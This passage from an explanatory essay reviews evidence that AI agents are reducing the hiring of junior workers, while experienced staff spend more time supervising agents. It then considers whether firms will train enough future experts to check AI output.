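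They find no economy-wide job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap among young workers is mostly due to firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

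The details fit the idea that agents replace execution before supervision. The declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown in those that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference between occupations predates the widespread use of generative AI. The difference is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. When they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the results are in the same direction but depend more on the choice of method.

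The payroll data also show no clear pay premium for supervisors yet. If experienced people were already scarce, employers should be bidding up their pay, but so far the change has been mostly in employment, not base pay. However, base pay excludes the bonuses and shares that many technology firms use to reward senior staff.

### What résumés and job postings show

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026). They used LinkedIn résumés to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had posted a job for someone to build the technology into its work, and 10,433 firms had.

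From early 2023, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell relative to other firms, and was down about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. The adopting firms hired fewer juniors, but their existing junior staff became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. Tasks that AI can do also disappeared from their advertisements for junior jobs.

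In principle, AI could also offset some of the loss by letting juniors take on work that used to require a senior, but there was little evidence of this in the postings.

The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before the models could do much junior work reliably. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If those expectations were too high, the decline could reverse. But agents have improved so much since 2023 that it is at least as likely that the firms were right about AI and cut hiring before it was ready.

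The most serious challenge is *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which uses résumé data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. It finds that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that moved to remote work (a correlation of 0.77). Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI often becomes too small to distinguish from zero.

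Lambert and Schindler's explanation also involves supervision. Juniors need seniors' time, and remote work makes both monitoring and teaching harder. They cite research in which engineers who sat near their coworkers got 18% more feedback, with younger and newer engineers benefiting most. They consider remote work a hopeful explanation because managers can learn to train people remotely.

They don't rule out an effect of AI, and their data end in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found remains when they control for exposure to remote work, and it kept growing in the first half of 2026. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is less open to this objection because it identifies firms that adopted AI instead of inferring exposure from occupations. However, firms that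 recruit AI specialists may also have more remote staff. Remote work probably accounts for some of the decline before 2025, but the data can't yet show how much.

Other studies find little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose work Lambert and Schindler summarize, linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to administrative records and found almost no change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But those two years ended before agents became reliable enough for daily work. Apart from payroll data, the best evidence for late 2026 comes from interviews. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This matches the payroll data, though Anthropic's customers are not typical employers.

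### How senior people spend their time

Employment figures don't show whether experts are doing more supervision. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, using open-source projects owned by Microsoft. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, that officially supported only five programming languages. The researchers compared projects in those languages with projects in others from July 2020 to July 2022.

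After the release, core contributors (the most active quarter) reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer code changes of their own, while the least active contributors made 43.5% more changes. Proposed changes needed slightly more rework before projects accepted them.

We would expect that pattern if AI lets novices produce more and experts have to check the extra work. But the increase in reviewing seems too small to explain the drop in writing. Someone who used to make 20 changes and do 10 reviews a month would now make about 16 changes and do fewer than 11 reviews, and one more review wouldn't normally displace four changes. The researchers also identified core contributors by how active they had been before the release, and unusually active people tend to slow down anyway. Comparing languages may not fully correct for this. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot. The preview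 only suggested code as people typed.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's staff were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded with "meta-work", the report's term for building tools to monitor agents and keeping watch over them. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

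According to the same summary, agents spend about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent, unlike an idle employee, draws no salary. The waiting shows that human attention limits how much the agents do, but paying for more of that attention would be worthwhile only if the extra output were useful.

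People at Anthropic also spend more time coordinating with each other. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

Juniors' share of new technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary, adds that about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

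Anthropic tripled in size within a year, while the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. If the technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled despite their smaller share. A company that grows this fast also needs people who can work independently from the first week, with or without AI.

Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgment more, relative to technical expertise and implementation. This shift is reasonable if the difficult part of the job is deciding what agents should do, but riskier if it is catching their mistakes, because the people who are good at checking seem to be those who know the subject.

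### Who trains the next supervisors

Firms have usually taught juniors by having them do routine work, which also paid for much of the teaching. Suppose a firm spends $150,000 over two years on a junior's pay and the time of the seniors who help her, and her work is worth $130,000, so training her costs the firm $20,000. Once trained, she will be worth $100,000 more to her employer than she costs, but there is a 60% chance she will have moved to another firm by then. The first firm can expect to get back $40,000, so it hires her.

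Now an agent can do the same routine work for $70,000, so the firm saves only that much by having her do it. Training her costs $80,000 and the firm still expects only $40,000 back, so it stops hiring. Yet she would have brought $100,000 to one firm or another, more than the cost of training her. Although each firm's decision is sensible, together they end up with too few supervisors.

Economists knew about this problem before AI. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment by Pallais, in which hiring an inexperienced worker revealed how good that worker was. Other employers could also see the worker's ability, so the worker got most of the benefit and the firm that took the risk got little. Beginners could in theory compensate the firm by accepting very low pay, but few can afford to.

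Catalini and colleagues describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms use AI to automate the routine work through which people become experts, just as they come to depend on experts to check AI agents. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models experts who each have a fixed number of tasks and hire one novice for each task that machines can't do. If machines take over six of an expert's ten tasks, the expert hires four novices instead of ten, so fewer people learn from each expert.

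The novices who remain may also learn less from their seniors. In an earlier study of Anthropic's engineers, one said that junior colleagues "don't come to me with questions as often". They may be getting good answers from Claude, but the senior sees less of what they don't understand.

A shortage would take a long time to appear. If experts work for 30 years and retire at a steady rate, about 3.3% of them leave each year. If firms train replacements for only half of them, the number of experts falls by about 1.7% of the original total each year, or 17% over a decade. The decline would start only when the juniors whom firms didn't hire would have become experts, which might be five or ten years later. Today's employment data can show that firms are hiring fewer beginners, but not that they are running out of supervisors.

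If supervisors become scarce, their pay should rise, which may prevent a severe shortage by giving young people a reason to pay for their own training and firms a reason to offer training in exchange for a promise to stay. But a student choosing a career has to guess what supervisors will earn in ten years, and might reasonably guess that models will no longer need supervision by then.

AI could also replace the lost practice. Catalini and colleagues propose simulated work, in which trainees handle many realistic cases quickly and get feedback on each. Surgeons and pilots already train partly this way. The trials in which an AI coached people while they did the work themselves are encouraging, but nobody has yet produced experienced supervisors by this method. Somebody also has to pay for hours of practice that produce nothing a client can use.

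Employers surveyed about white-collar work in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) expected more jobs involving oversight of AI. If they create these jobs, some could give beginners a new way to enter a field. That would require beginners to be able to learn the subject on the job, and a firm that pays people to approve an agent's output quickly has little reason to let them learn.

The automators answer that models will improve faster than experts retire, so the shortage of supervisors won't matter. On tasks that a computer can check, they may be right well within a decade. On other tasks, a firm that trains supervisors it turns out not to need loses the money it spent on them, $80,000 each in the example, but a firm that trains nobody and turns out to need them will have to compete for the few that other firms trained, and new ones will take years to learn the work.
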